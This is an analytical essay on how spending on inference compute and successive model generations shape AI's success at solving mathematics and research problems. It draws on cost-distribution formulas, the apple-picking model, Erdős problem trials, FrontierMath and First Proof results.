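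To predict what share of a set of problems a model can solve at a given budget, a forecaster needs to know how the costs of solving them are distributed. A reasonable first guess is that the logarithms of these costs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Rybin's bill is a product of four factors, and problems differ in how much of each they need. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. The fit will be rough because there are only four factors and they are probably not independent.

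The distribution has two parameters, the median *m* and the spread *s*. Half of the problems cost less than *m* to solve. The spread is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of cost, so about two-thirds of the problems cost within a factor of 10 to the power *s* of the median. The squares of independent spreads add, so if Rybin's four factors varied independently across problems, each with a spread of one order of magnitude, the total spread would be the square root of four, or two orders of magnitude.

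If every problem gets a budget *B*, the model has at least an even chance on every problem whose solving cost is no more than *B*. The share of such problems is

Share solved = Φ((log₁₀ *B* − log₁₀ *m*) / *s*)

The expression in the outer brackets is the distance between the budget and the median, measured in spreads. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts this distance into the share of problems solved. That share is about 2 percent when the budget is two spreads below the median, 16 percent at one spread below, 50 percent at the median, 84 percent at one spread above, and 98 percent at two spreads above.

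The table applies the formula to three invented sets of problems, each with a median solving cost of $1 million.

| Budget per problem | Spread of 0.5 orders | Spread of 1 order | Spread of 2 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 2% |
| $10,000 | under 0.01% | 2% | 16% |
| $100,000 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| $1 million | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $10 million | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| $100 million | over 99.99% | 98% | 84% |
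| $10 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 98% |

If the spread *s* is half an order of magnitude, the model goes from solving almost nothing to almost everything as the budget rises from $100,000 to $10 million. If *s* is two orders of magnitude, the same change requires a rise from $100 to $10 billion. The same formula can therefore produce a step or a gradual curve, depending on *s*, and much of the disagreement between the single-turning-point and gradual accounts is about how large *s* is.

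A wide spread also makes early successes misleadingly cheap. With a budget of $100 for each of 1,000 problems from the right-hand column, the model solves about 23 for at most $100,000, or about $4,400 per solution. At $10,000 each, it solves about 159, for at most $63,000 per solution. At $1 million each, it solves 500, for at most $2 million per solution. Someone who saw only the first 23 solutions, and not the number of failures, might conclude that the whole set could be solved cheaply.

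A forecaster needs to know the share of problems solved at two or more budgets to estimate the spread of solving costs. OpenAI's October release contained full solutions to about 6 percent of the 4,000 problems on its list, at a modest budget. If the spread is half an order of magnitude, a budget about six times larger would solve half the list. If it is two orders, solving half would take more than 1,000 times the budget. The share solved should rise in a nearly straight line from about 20 to 80 percent when plotted against budget on a logarithmic axis. This fits METR's remark that many published results on inference compute are roughly straight lines when plotted this way.

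The formula also helps make Depue's claim precise. Suppose two fields have the same median solving cost of $1 million and a spread of two orders of magnitude. If people spend $1 million per problem in the first field and $10,000 in the second, AI will solve 50 percent of the first field's problems and 16 percent of the second's. But if the second field's median is 100 times higher, the same gap will appear even when both budgets are $1 million per problem. Compute therefore determines which fields advance only if budgets vary more across fields than solving costs do.

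### How sharp a step can be

So far the calculation treats a problem as solved once the model has an even chance of solving it, but the chance on each problem also rises gradually with the budget. If attempts are independent, raising it from 10 to 90 percent takes about 22 times the budget. This rise roughly follows a cumulative bell curve with a spread, *t*, of about half an order of magnitude. To estimate the expected share solved, a forecaster can replace *s* in the formula with the square root of *s*² + *t*².

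This makes almost no difference to the widest set, whose spread goes from 2 to about 2.06. In the narrowest set, the rise from 2 to 98 percent now runs from about $39,000 to $26 million instead of from $100,000 to $10 million. Even if every problem had the same solving cost, the budget for independent attempts would have to grow about 194-fold to raise the expected share of problems solved from 2 to 98 percent. A sharper step would require spending the money on something more effective than repeated attempts. Longer reasoning might be more effective if a problem becomes solvable only once the model can finish the whole argument in one run.

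### Problems that no budget solves

The formula assumes that enough spending on compute will eventually solve any problem. Brown himself gives a counterexample. A model without reference material will not recall Abraham Lincoln's date of birth any better after a week of reasoning than after a short period. Sudoku is at the other extreme, because a model can solve it by filling in numbers at random until they fit. Brown says most tasks fall between the two.

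But sudoku also shows that the compute needed to solve a problem may be finite and still far too large to be practical. A puzzle with 30 squares already filled in leaves 51 to guess, and there are about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them. Similarly, a computer could in principle find a proof of any theorem that has one in Lean by listing every possible proof in order of length and checking each one, but it wouldn't get far down the list on any realistic budget. In practice, success depends on whether the model guesses well enough to bring the required compute within reach.

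Brown discussed this with Francois Chaubard in an interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*. Chaubard imagined a model trained only on bubble sort, a slow method that puts a list in order by repeatedly swapping neighbours. He argued that no amount of inference compute would lead it to merge sort, a much faster method that sorts parts of the list separately and then combines them. Brown agreed about a model trained that narrowly. But a model trained on varied material may have a small chance of finding the better method, and it is easy to verify that the new method sorts the list faster. As long as that chance is above zero, finding the method takes a finite amount of compute.

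In practice the two are hard to tell apart. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI spent a lot of compute on the sixth problem, and its model eventually gave "no answer". Alex Wei, who led the work, told Sequoia Capital that the problem was out of reach of the best models of the time. He thought they were better at problems that need many small steps than at those that need a leap of insight. Brown has seen something similar in his own research. Current models made his old poker algorithms about 1,000 times faster but, even with a lot of time, failed to find a better algorithm than any published one. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5-Pro solves 0.4 percent of minor open problems in a single attempt. He suspects that this mostly reflects a few problems the model can solve, rather than a small chance of solving each one.

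Unsolvable problems limit how high the curve can rise. If the model has no chance on a share *u* of the problems, the share solved becomes (1 − *u*) times the original formula. In the widest set in the table, a budget of $1 million per problem solved half of the problems. If 20 percent of the full set is out of reach and the rest follow the same distribution, solving half takes about $4.3 million per problem. If 40 percent is out of reach, it takes about $86 million. If 50 percent or more is out of reach, no budget is enough. So even if the curve is gradual, spending alone may not be enough to solve more than half of the problems.

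### Fields where thinking is not the main cost

Most of the examples come from mathematics and programming, where computing is often the largest expense. METR recommends that the cost axis include all expenses, including experiments. If a drug project needs $10,000 of inference and $10 million of laboratory work, spending ten times as much on inference would raise the total budget by less than 1 percent, and free inference would save only 0.1 percent. More reasoning might still help by avoiding bad experiments, but the number of tokens would be a poor measure of how close the project was to success.

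Experiments also take time. In the September interview, Brown said that experiments hold back AI research, whereas mathematics is limited almost entirely by thinking. Experiments should be an even greater limit in biology or materials science. The formula could still describe the share of problems solved in those fields, but only if *B* includes laboratory costs as well as inference costs, and someone would have to measure *m* and *s* again.

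### Better models move the whole curve

The cost of solving a problem depends on which model is used. The unit distance problem is a rough example. OpenAI published a 120-page summary of its unreleased model's reasoning. Rybin assumes that the full reasoning was 20 times as long and estimates that it came to at most two million tokens, or $100 at the highest price he knew of for running a model. Brown estimates that GPT-5.5 would have needed between $1,000 and $100,000 to solve the same problem. Both figures are guesses, and Rybin's leaves out any failed attempts, but together they suggest that the better model cut the cost by at least a factor of ten.

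Brown credits the model more than the budget for the Navier–Stokes result too. He told Patel that using many agents is a very effective way to increase inference compute, but 许 quotes him as giving the use of many agents less than 10 percent of the credit for the solution. The main reason, he said, was that OpenAI had trained a very strong general model. OpenAI hadn't tried the problem with a single agent, so he had no experiment to support the figure. The concession is still notable because Brown works on groups of agents and argues that capability depends on spending.

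In the formula, only the ratio of *B* to *m* matters, so a model that makes every problem ten times cheaper has the same effect as a tenfold increase in budget. Real improvements are less uniform. METR suspects that new models make the most difference at high budgets, where they achieve results that were almost impossible for older models at any price. AISI likewise finds that newer models benefit more from extra compute than older ones do. A new model may therefore simultaneously lower the median cost, change the spread of costs and reduce the share of problems that are out of reach.

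These improvements are coming fast enough that a curve that rises gradually with compute spending could look sudden over time. Brown told No Priors that the cost of solving the unit distance problem probably falls by a factor of ten or 100 with each new model. If this held for every problem in the widest set and OpenAI kept releasing models every two or three months, the share solved on a constant budget would rise from 2 to 98 percent in 16 to 24 months with tenfold drops in cost, or in eight to 12 months with hundredfold drops.

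The rise would also come in jumps. If each new model cut costs tenfold and the budget stayed at $10,000 per problem, the share of problems solved would rise from 16 percent to 31, 50, 69 and then 84 percent with the next four models. Between releases, the share would stay the same unless somebody spent more.

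## The case for a jump with each new generation of models

The jump-per-model account holds that extra spending on an existing model soon stops helping and that the remaining problems require a better model, whereas on the gradual account anyone who spends enough can get many of the next model's results early. The fullest version of the jump account is the apple-picking model, which Cunningham and Shetty, two researchers at METR, published in April 2026. They had AI research in mind, especially optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a number such as a model's training time.

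Agents have improved algorithms that experts had already studied closely, but they have not replaced the experts. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. About 20 of the 700 or so changes it tried worked, and together they cut the training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but they were changes like adjusted settings, and he didn't consider them groundbreaking. The puzzle is why running such an agent again doesn't produce the same gain.

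### Low and high apples

The tree in the model is a single problem, and each apple is a possible improvement. A human can reach every apple but picks slowly. A robot, which stands for an AI agent, picks more apples for the same money but can't reach above a certain height. An apple counts as low-hanging if the agent can find that improvement, whether or not people would call it easy.

In the main drawing, a human and a robot have each picked four apples. The robot has taken its four from the bottom of the tree, so it has little left to pick. Most economic models of AI research track only the total number of apples picked, and would treat the two trees as identical. Cunningham and Shetty keep separate counts for the low and the high apples:

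Share of apples left = λ × exp(−*hH* − *aA*) + (1 − λ) × exp(−*hH*)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, *H* and *A* are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and *h* and *a* are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can reach. Both terms use the exponential function, exp, because apples get harder to find as fewer remain, so picking slows down.

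The table applies the equation to an invented tree. A human picks just under a tenth of the remaining apples for each $1,000 spent. The agent can reach 30 percent of the apples and picks them ten times as fast per dollar as a human.

| Amount spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $8,000 | 30% | 55% |
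| $16,000 | 30% | 80% |

The agent is ahead of the human until each has spent about $3,400. A second agent adds little because it looks for the same easy gains as the first. If one agent has spent $2,000, a second with the same budget adds less than 4 percentage points, while a second human would add 15 to the first human's total.

Someone who can hire both agents and people should spend about the first $1,350 on agents and the rest on people. The people then pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before the agent arrived. The agent moves the work forward once but doesn't change its pace, whereas in the standard models of AI-assisted research, better AI permanently speeds up progress.

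The next jump comes with a new model, which is like a taller robot that can reach more of the apples. Suppose the new model can reach half of them, and agents have already spent $4,000 on the tree. Spending another $4,000 on the old model would add about half a percentage point to the share of apples picked, while spending it on the new model would add about 20 points.

The jumps could grow if AI agents' discoveries improve AI itself. In an extension of the apple-picking model, each generation of agents makes every improvement it can, and those improvements make the next generation more capable. This process sustains itself only if enough further improvements lie just beyond the current generation's abilities. If they do, and AI eventually becomes more capable than humans, the series of jumps could end in something like a single turning point.

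### How much work an agent is worth

Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about a month of professional effort before their progress stalled. The introduction to the same essay gives the figure as about a week.

In July, METR (2026) tried to measure this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. It gave agents built on six models up to $10,000 each for computing and experiments, then looked for each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human would make the same progress. The horizon in the table above is about $3,400. From interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimated that people need roughly $2,500 of labour to cut training time by 1 percent.

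GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. The highest, for Claude Opus 4.8, would pay for 22 hours of work, about half a working week, at the $150 an hour METR assumed. If each human improvement really costs four times as much, the horizon rises to 96 hours, still well short of a working month. One possible reason for the low figures is that earlier agents had already contributed to the version of the algorithm METR started from, leaving fewer easy improvements to find.

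The agents mostly improved the algorithm quickly and then slowed down, as the apple-picking model predicts. That model also predicts that each doubling of spending eventually adds less than the one before, until further spending adds nothing. But the newer AI models kept gaining about as much from each doubling, well into the thousands of dollars. METR's test therefore showed diminishing returns per dollar for these models, but no clear point at which more spending stopped helping.

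### Glazer's two steps

Elliot Glazer thinks autonomous mathematics has had two step changes, though he doubted that Astra was one. In a post that thezvi reproduced in August 2026, he named the OpenAI models o3 and Sol, and called everything else "the long arc of scaling". OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released Sol more than a year later.

Glazer's view rules out both a single jump and a purely smooth curve. It also conflicts with the strictest jump-per-model account, because he thinks most new models are not jumps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) lists 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026. Of these, Glazer counts only o3 as a jump.

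The evidence that o3 was a jump is fairly strong. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, AI scores took four years to rise from 0 to 5 percent, and o3 then scored 75.7 percent. François Chollet, a co-founder of the organisation behind the test, called this a "step-function increase" in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). Using 172 times as much compute raised o3's score only to 87.5 percent, so the new model made far more difference than the extra compute.

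The cause of the jump in mathematics is less clear. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25 percent of FrontierMath, but the forum post *o3* says the score for a single attempt was probably about 7 percent. Extra compute may therefore explain much of the difference. According to thezvi, an OpenAI researcher also said that o3 came from scaling up the kind of training behind its predecessor, o1, which suggests that results can jump without a new method.

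Glazer's choice of Sol rests more on his own judgement. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports scores of 162 for Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra on an index that combines many benchmarks. These small differences fit his view that Astra was not a step beyond Sol. Results on the hardest problems suggest a larger gap. Astra solved two of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems within a $300 limit, while Sol and three other models solved none within the same limit, though two solutions are too few to settle the matter.

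### Bursts of results

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that AI had helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 Erdős problems. For about a month, models were solving some of them without human help. Then these solutions stopped, although Tao knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every problem. This burst and stall is the pattern to expect if progress jumps with each new generation of models.

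Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres into the air in a dark mountain range. They clear the lowest walls, including some that people had missed, but they can't hold on partway up a higher wall and jump again from there. He thought a big advance in the models might let them clear a few more walls.

Tao said that in systematic tests, AI solved any given problem perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the time. If AI had even a 1 percent chance of solving each of the 600 or so unsolved problems, trying them all three times would have produced about 18 solutions. Tao knew of no new solutions that AI had found by itself. This suggests that the earlier successes came from a few problems within the models' reach, and that AI had almost no chance of solving most of the others.

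Another burst of solutions followed in the autumn. Thomas Bloom, who chose the 68 problems for Epoch AI, estimated that by August AI had solved only three to five other problems of similar importance and difficulty. Epoch AI reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by late October.

A burst alone is weak evidence for a staircase, because a rush of spending on a new model can also cause one.

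### Flat stretches and new problems

A better test is to keep the model fixed and spend more. Astra solved two of the 68 problems in all ten attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 per attempt, sometimes solved another three, and never solved the remaining 63. A sharp limit on which problems the model can solve would produce this pattern. But the same pattern would appear if the cost of solving a problem varied widely, because few problems would then cost about as much as Epoch AI was spending.

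The three intermediate problems favour the gradual account. Their solutions cost between $363 and $1,384, above the original $300 limit, so larger budgets did help. Epoch AI did not systematically test how the number of problems solved grows with spending, leaving that to future work.

The gradual and jump accounts differ most clearly on which problems a new model solves. If the new model only makes every problem ten times cheaper to solve, it will solve the same problems the old model would have solved with ten times the money. If each generation brings a jump, most of the problems the new model solves will be ones the old model could not have solved on any realistic budget.

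McFadyen and colleagues looked for this difference by giving models five attempts at each task under each set of conditions, with budgets of millions of tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts succeeded. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks, and they solved those tasks more reliably on five. They used significantly fewer tokens per solution on only four, not including FrontierMath. The gains came mainly from solving more tasks and solving them more often, as the jump-per-model account predicts.

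However, an old model that failed a task within a limit of 10 million tokens might still have solved it with a billion. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems. On that benchmark, later models generally kept improving up to larger token budgets than the two oldest did, so any plateau now starts at a larger budget.

Other comparisons show considerable overlap between what new and older models can solve. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, 11 of which earlier models had already solved. When Alpöge tried an older model on OpenAI's ten August results, it reproduced half of them. A new model's results can overlap much more with what an older model could solve than with what people had used it to solve.

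### How a staircase becomes a slope

McFadyen and colleagues list 12 models, which came out about one a month on average. Even if each model had a fixed limit a few percentage points above the last one's, a graph with one point per quarter would show a steady climb.

People also need time to put a model's abilities to use. In the invented example of the apple tree, a robot with $500 a month to spend would pick 39 percent of the apples within its reach by the end of the first month, 78 percent by the end of the third and 95 percent by the end of the sixth. If a taller robot arrived after three months, the second jump would begin before the first had finished.

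Falling prices and rising budgets further blur the jumps between generations. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that any fixed level of ability becomes far cheaper over time, while achieving the best performance requires more and more spending. As prices fall, people with small budgets can use abilities that only large companies could afford at first. Their results then arrive between releases, so progress doesn't come only when a new model is released.

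New discoveries can also make it possible to solve problems that were previously too hard. Cunningham and Shetty leave this out of their equations but expect it to make actual progress smoother. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's October release could use them for many new things. AI agents could presumably do the same without waiting for a new model.

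The size of the jump may also differ between fields. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained the most in mathematics and computer hacking, and much less in medical questions and one of the two software benchmarks. Within AI research, Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to help more with prompts, which take few resources to test, than with the initial training of large models, where testing a change takes many. They also assume that progress depends only on thinking, whereas in a laboratory science the gains from a new model would be spread over the time the experiments take.

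A deeper difficulty is that which problems a model can solve may depend on its compute budget. Two months earlier, Cunningham (2026) argued in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* that models trained against real-world results have high returns to compute on individual problems, and that it can be worthwhile to use billions of tokens on a single problem. The two essays are compatible if a long search helps only with problems the model can already solve. But if it also lets the model solve harder problems, the size of each jump depends on how much people spend, and a forecaster can't measure it without stating a budget.

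## Whether spending more compute keeps solving more problems

The gradual and jump-per-model accounts differ on how long extra spending on an existing model keeps producing solutions. Experiments can settle this by showing how to interpret Rybin's estimate that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4 percent of minor open problems in a single attempt. The model may be able to solve only 0.4 percent of the problems, or it may have a 0.4 percent chance of solving any of them on each attempt. Rybin leaned towards the first reading but wanted more experiments.

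### Two readings of 0.4 percent

Suppose the model has a 0.4 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is 0.996 to the power *n*, which falls to one half after 173 attempts. GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 per problem in First Proof, a test on unpublished research mathematics. At that price, an even chance of solving one problem would cost about $2,100, and a 90 percent chance, which takes 575 attempts, would cost about $6,900. For just over $2 million, anyone with a reliable way to check the answers could expect to solve half of a list of 1,000 minor open problems.

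Now suppose the model always solves 0.4 percent of the problems and never solves the others. It would solve four of the 1,000 for $12,000, and spending more would not increase that number.

The model might also have a small chance of solving some problems and no chance of solving the rest. The table compares such a case with the two extremes. In all three cases, the model solves 0.4 percent of the problems on the list at the first attempt.

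| Attempts per problem | 0.4% chance on every problem | 4% chance on a tenth of the problems | Certain success on 0.4% of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 4% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 33% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 173 | 50% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 10% | 0.4% |

A few retries are enough to rule out the last column, since they would start to solve new problems. But the first two columns are almost the same after ten attempts and differ clearly only at around 100. An experimenter who stopped at ten could not tell whether the curve would level off at 10 percent or keep rising.

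### What repeated attempts have found

In an early test on problems with known answers, a second run solved some new problems but mostly repeated the first run's successes. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro attempted the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier twice and solved six each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a combined total of eight, so the model solved four problems in both runs. If it had the same 12.5 percent chance of solving each problem in each run, the average overlap would be less than one problem.

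Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next. The same calculation gives an estimate of 6 × 6 / 4, or nine, problems within GPT-5 Pro's reach. That is probably too low, because a problem the model rarely solves is likely to go unsolved in both runs.

Repeated attempts at open problems show an even sharper contrast. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems in all ten attempts, six at one problem and four at the other. On initial inspection, the solutions to each problem contain three distinct arguments. A success rate of a few percent on every problem would almost never produce ten successes out of ten, so the simplest version of Rybin's second reading is wrong for this list.

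The failures are much harder to interpret. Astra made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the other problems. If each attempt had a 0.4 percent chance of success, the expected number of solutions would be 0.7, and there would be about an even chance of finding none. The failures only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an average success rate above about 1.7 percent. Astra may therefore have a small chance on many of the problems it has never solved.

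Showing that a problem is out of reach is very expensive. Epoch AI would need 748 failed attempts in a row on one problem to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a 0.4 percent chance of success per attempt. At $300 each, those attempts would cost about $224,000, roughly what Epoch AI spent on the whole list of problems.

For funders, the distinction may matter less than the rising cost of each solution. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, since a $300 attempt succeeded about 3 percent of the time. The three solutions that came from later attempts cost about $67,000 each. The $67,000 figure somewhat overstates the increase, because part of the money went to solving the first two problems again.

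### Why the same model fails again and again

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, the mathematician Naskręcki examines how 11 attempts at his own FrontierMath problem went wrong. The model started from scratch each time and used at least about 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The problem asks for a large whole number. The official solution has seven steps, and Naskręcki scored each attempt out of seven.

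Only one of the 11 attempts succeeded, with a score of seven. The other ten averaged 2.2, and the best of them scored 4.5. All 11 found at least part of the first two steps. Three missed the third step completely, and only the successful attempt fully worked out the last, which uses a symmetry to simplify the final calculation. Most of the failures came at the same few difficult steps, whereas small random slips would have been scattered across the steps.

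Some of the wrong answers were also wrong in the same way. Three attempts guessed the number by extrapolating from small cases, and all three were 6.4 to 6.8 percent too high, so averaging them would not have corrected the error.

The model's scores depended heavily on how it used its tokens. The five failed attempts that submitted code averaged 3.4 points, while the four that used no tokens to develop an algorithm averaged 0.6. If developers could steer every attempt towards writing code, they might raise the success rate without a larger token budget.

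Eleven attempts are too few to estimate how many a solution takes. The observed success rate of one in 11 implies that the model needs eight attempts for a 50 percent chance of solving the problem. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.2 to 41 percent, so the number needed could be anywhere from two to about 300. The model's output also didn't show when it was right. It described the correct answer as "our best guess", and Epoch AI could recognise the success only because it already had the answer.

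### How scores rise with the budget

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of larger token budgets across many problems. In their main experiment, they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five kinds of task with known solutions or marking schemes. They raised the token limits far above usual, had each model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of space, and let it submit up to 999 answers. They also used earlier data from two sets of computer-hacking tasks, for a total of seven benchmarks.

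The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the largest one tested. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column converts each result to the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
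| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the budget limit, and the apparent plateau reflects a budget that grew by only 37 percent. HealthBench scores are flat, since using more than 600 times as many tokens barely raised them. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it has a range of plus or minus 11 points and is based on only 12 problems.

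Larger compute budgets can therefore help a great deal in one field and hardly at all in another. None of these benchmarks includes an open scientific question, so even the results for medicine and software are weak evidence about research in those fields.

A model can also stop improving with more tokens either because it has reached the limit of its ability or because it has little of the task left to complete. In a simulated 32-stage attack on a computer network, the oldest and newest of five models both stopped improving before they reached the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the stages. On the 71 other hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

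The results also depend on whether the model learns that an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25 percentage points when the researchers told the model whether each one was correct, but only nine when they didn't. On FrontierMath, the gain was 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Ninety percent of the FrontierMath gain came within the first three submissions.

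The scoring is lenient in both conditions, because a task counted as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. This scoring is fair for an open problem only if a tool like Lean can pick out the correct answer.

### Plateaus across many models

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers many more models. He grouped published benchmark results by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best in each group. Most of the plateaus he found moved to larger token budgets over time.

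His estimate that 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one of training compute rests partly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70 percent, the models with more training needed about 111,000 tokens, and models with a tenth as much training needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. Both figures fall within earlier researchers' estimates of one to two orders.

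The amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute also varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On another benchmark, the smaller model gained more. He found that larger models generally benefited most from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks, where a developer would most want to replace training with inference.

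His plateaus are weaker evidence about open problems than Epoch AI's repeated attempts. Different models appear at different budgets, so the curves don't show what happens when one model gets more tokens. Several of the benchmarks are also exams with a maximum score of 100 percent, so their curves have to flatten eventually.

### What a straight line costs

Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that charts of inference compute are easy to misread. The compute axis is usually logarithmic, so a straight line looks like steady progress even though each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

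Ord's rule of thumb is that raising the share of problems solved from 20 to 80 percent, the nearly straight part of the curve, typically takes 100 times as much compute. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, followed this pattern on a mathematics competition.

Running a model many times and keeping any correct answer produces a similar line, so a straight line doesn't prove that longer reasoning works better than repeated attempts. Ord guessed that o1 did better than this brute-force approach, but OpenAI had published too little data to show by how much.

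Ord's reading also weakens the case that o3 was a jump over o1. Its scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles were far above o1's best of 32 percent, but OpenAI never tested the two models at the same cost. The cheaper o3 run used more than ten times as much compute as the cheapest comparable o1 run, and the more expensive one, at about $3,000 per puzzle, used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI had also trained o3 specifically for these puzzles. Ord thought o3 was probably better at equal cost, but that the published results were weak evidence for it.

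He would be more impressed by a model whose curve rose more steeply or levelled off at a higher score. If the curve only shifted left, the model would be reaching the same scores with less compute, by a constant factor. If progress comes in a jump with each model, each new model should raise the level at which the curve flattens.

Ord's hundredfold rule can also be used to estimate how widely problems vary in the compute needed to solve them. In the bell-curve formula from the gradual account, the climb from 20 to 80 percent solved covers about 1.7 standard deviations. If that climb takes two orders of magnitude more compute, one standard deviation is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. About two-thirds of the problems would then need compute within a factor of 16 of the median. That range is too wide for a sudden step, but narrow enough that a few new models, each cutting the compute needed tenfold,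 would take a benchmark from mostly unsolved to mostly solved.

The results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest that scores rise more slowly with compute than Ord's rule implies. The rule implies a gain of 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, but scores on FrontierMath rose by about 12. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take more than 100,000 times the compute. The 12-point figure is an average that includes older models whose scores had already levelled off, so it probably understates what a current model would gain.

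### First Proof

First Proof is closer to real research than most benchmarks, though its problems have known answers. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own work but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They ran four AI systems themselves in May and June 2026, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty experts reviewed the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

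Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. Three of the four systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so they are useful for comparing budgets. OpenAI's entry sent the model a single request per problem. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot system, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), were harnesses, software that calls a model many times to develop and check an answer. The table gives the cost and result for the first four problems.

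| Problem | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, computability | $13, passed | $49, passed | $189, passed |
| 2, discrete geometry | $12, passed | $86, passed | $562, passed |
| 3, discrete probability | $16, failed | $712, passed | $637, failed |
| 4, metric geometry | $10, failed | $951, failed | $208, failed |
| Average for all problems attempted | $12 | $354 | $480 |

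On the first two problems, the harnesses spent far more than necessary. On the third, ProofCouncil found a correct solution that the referees considered new, while GPT-5.5 Pro alone failed. UCLA's system spent nearly as much as ProofCouncil and also failed, so the larger budget alone was not enough. On the fourth, no system made substantial progress, although ProofCouncil spent more on it than on any other problem.

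The remaining system, Princeton's Momus, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and cost about $101 per problem. The referees rejected its answers to the first two problems, but a technical fault had corrupted part of its run, so its results are weak evidence of how much its budget helped.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its harness solved six of nine problems and GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four. This count leaves out the sixth problem because a fault lost the harness's answer. GPT-5.5 Pro's four solutions cost about $26 each, including the cost of its failures. The harness cost about $3,080 more in total and solved two more problems, so each additional solution cost about $1,540. The harness's developers had not tried to keep costs down and expect that a more efficient version could do about as well for less.

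The organisers' preliminary tests also suggest that extra compute helped. Before choosing the problems, they tried several models, including GPT-5.5 at its two highest reasoning settings, with a limit of 30 minutes. None solved any of the final ten. GPT-5.5 Pro then solved at least four, though it is a different product and its prompt told it to work very hard.

First Proof (2026) published a third batch of results in October. GPT-6 Astra, again with a single request per problem, solved seven of ten new problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, now built mainly around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Humanize, a harness for the weaker open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, although it cost about $2,000, more than 50 times as much as Astra's entry.

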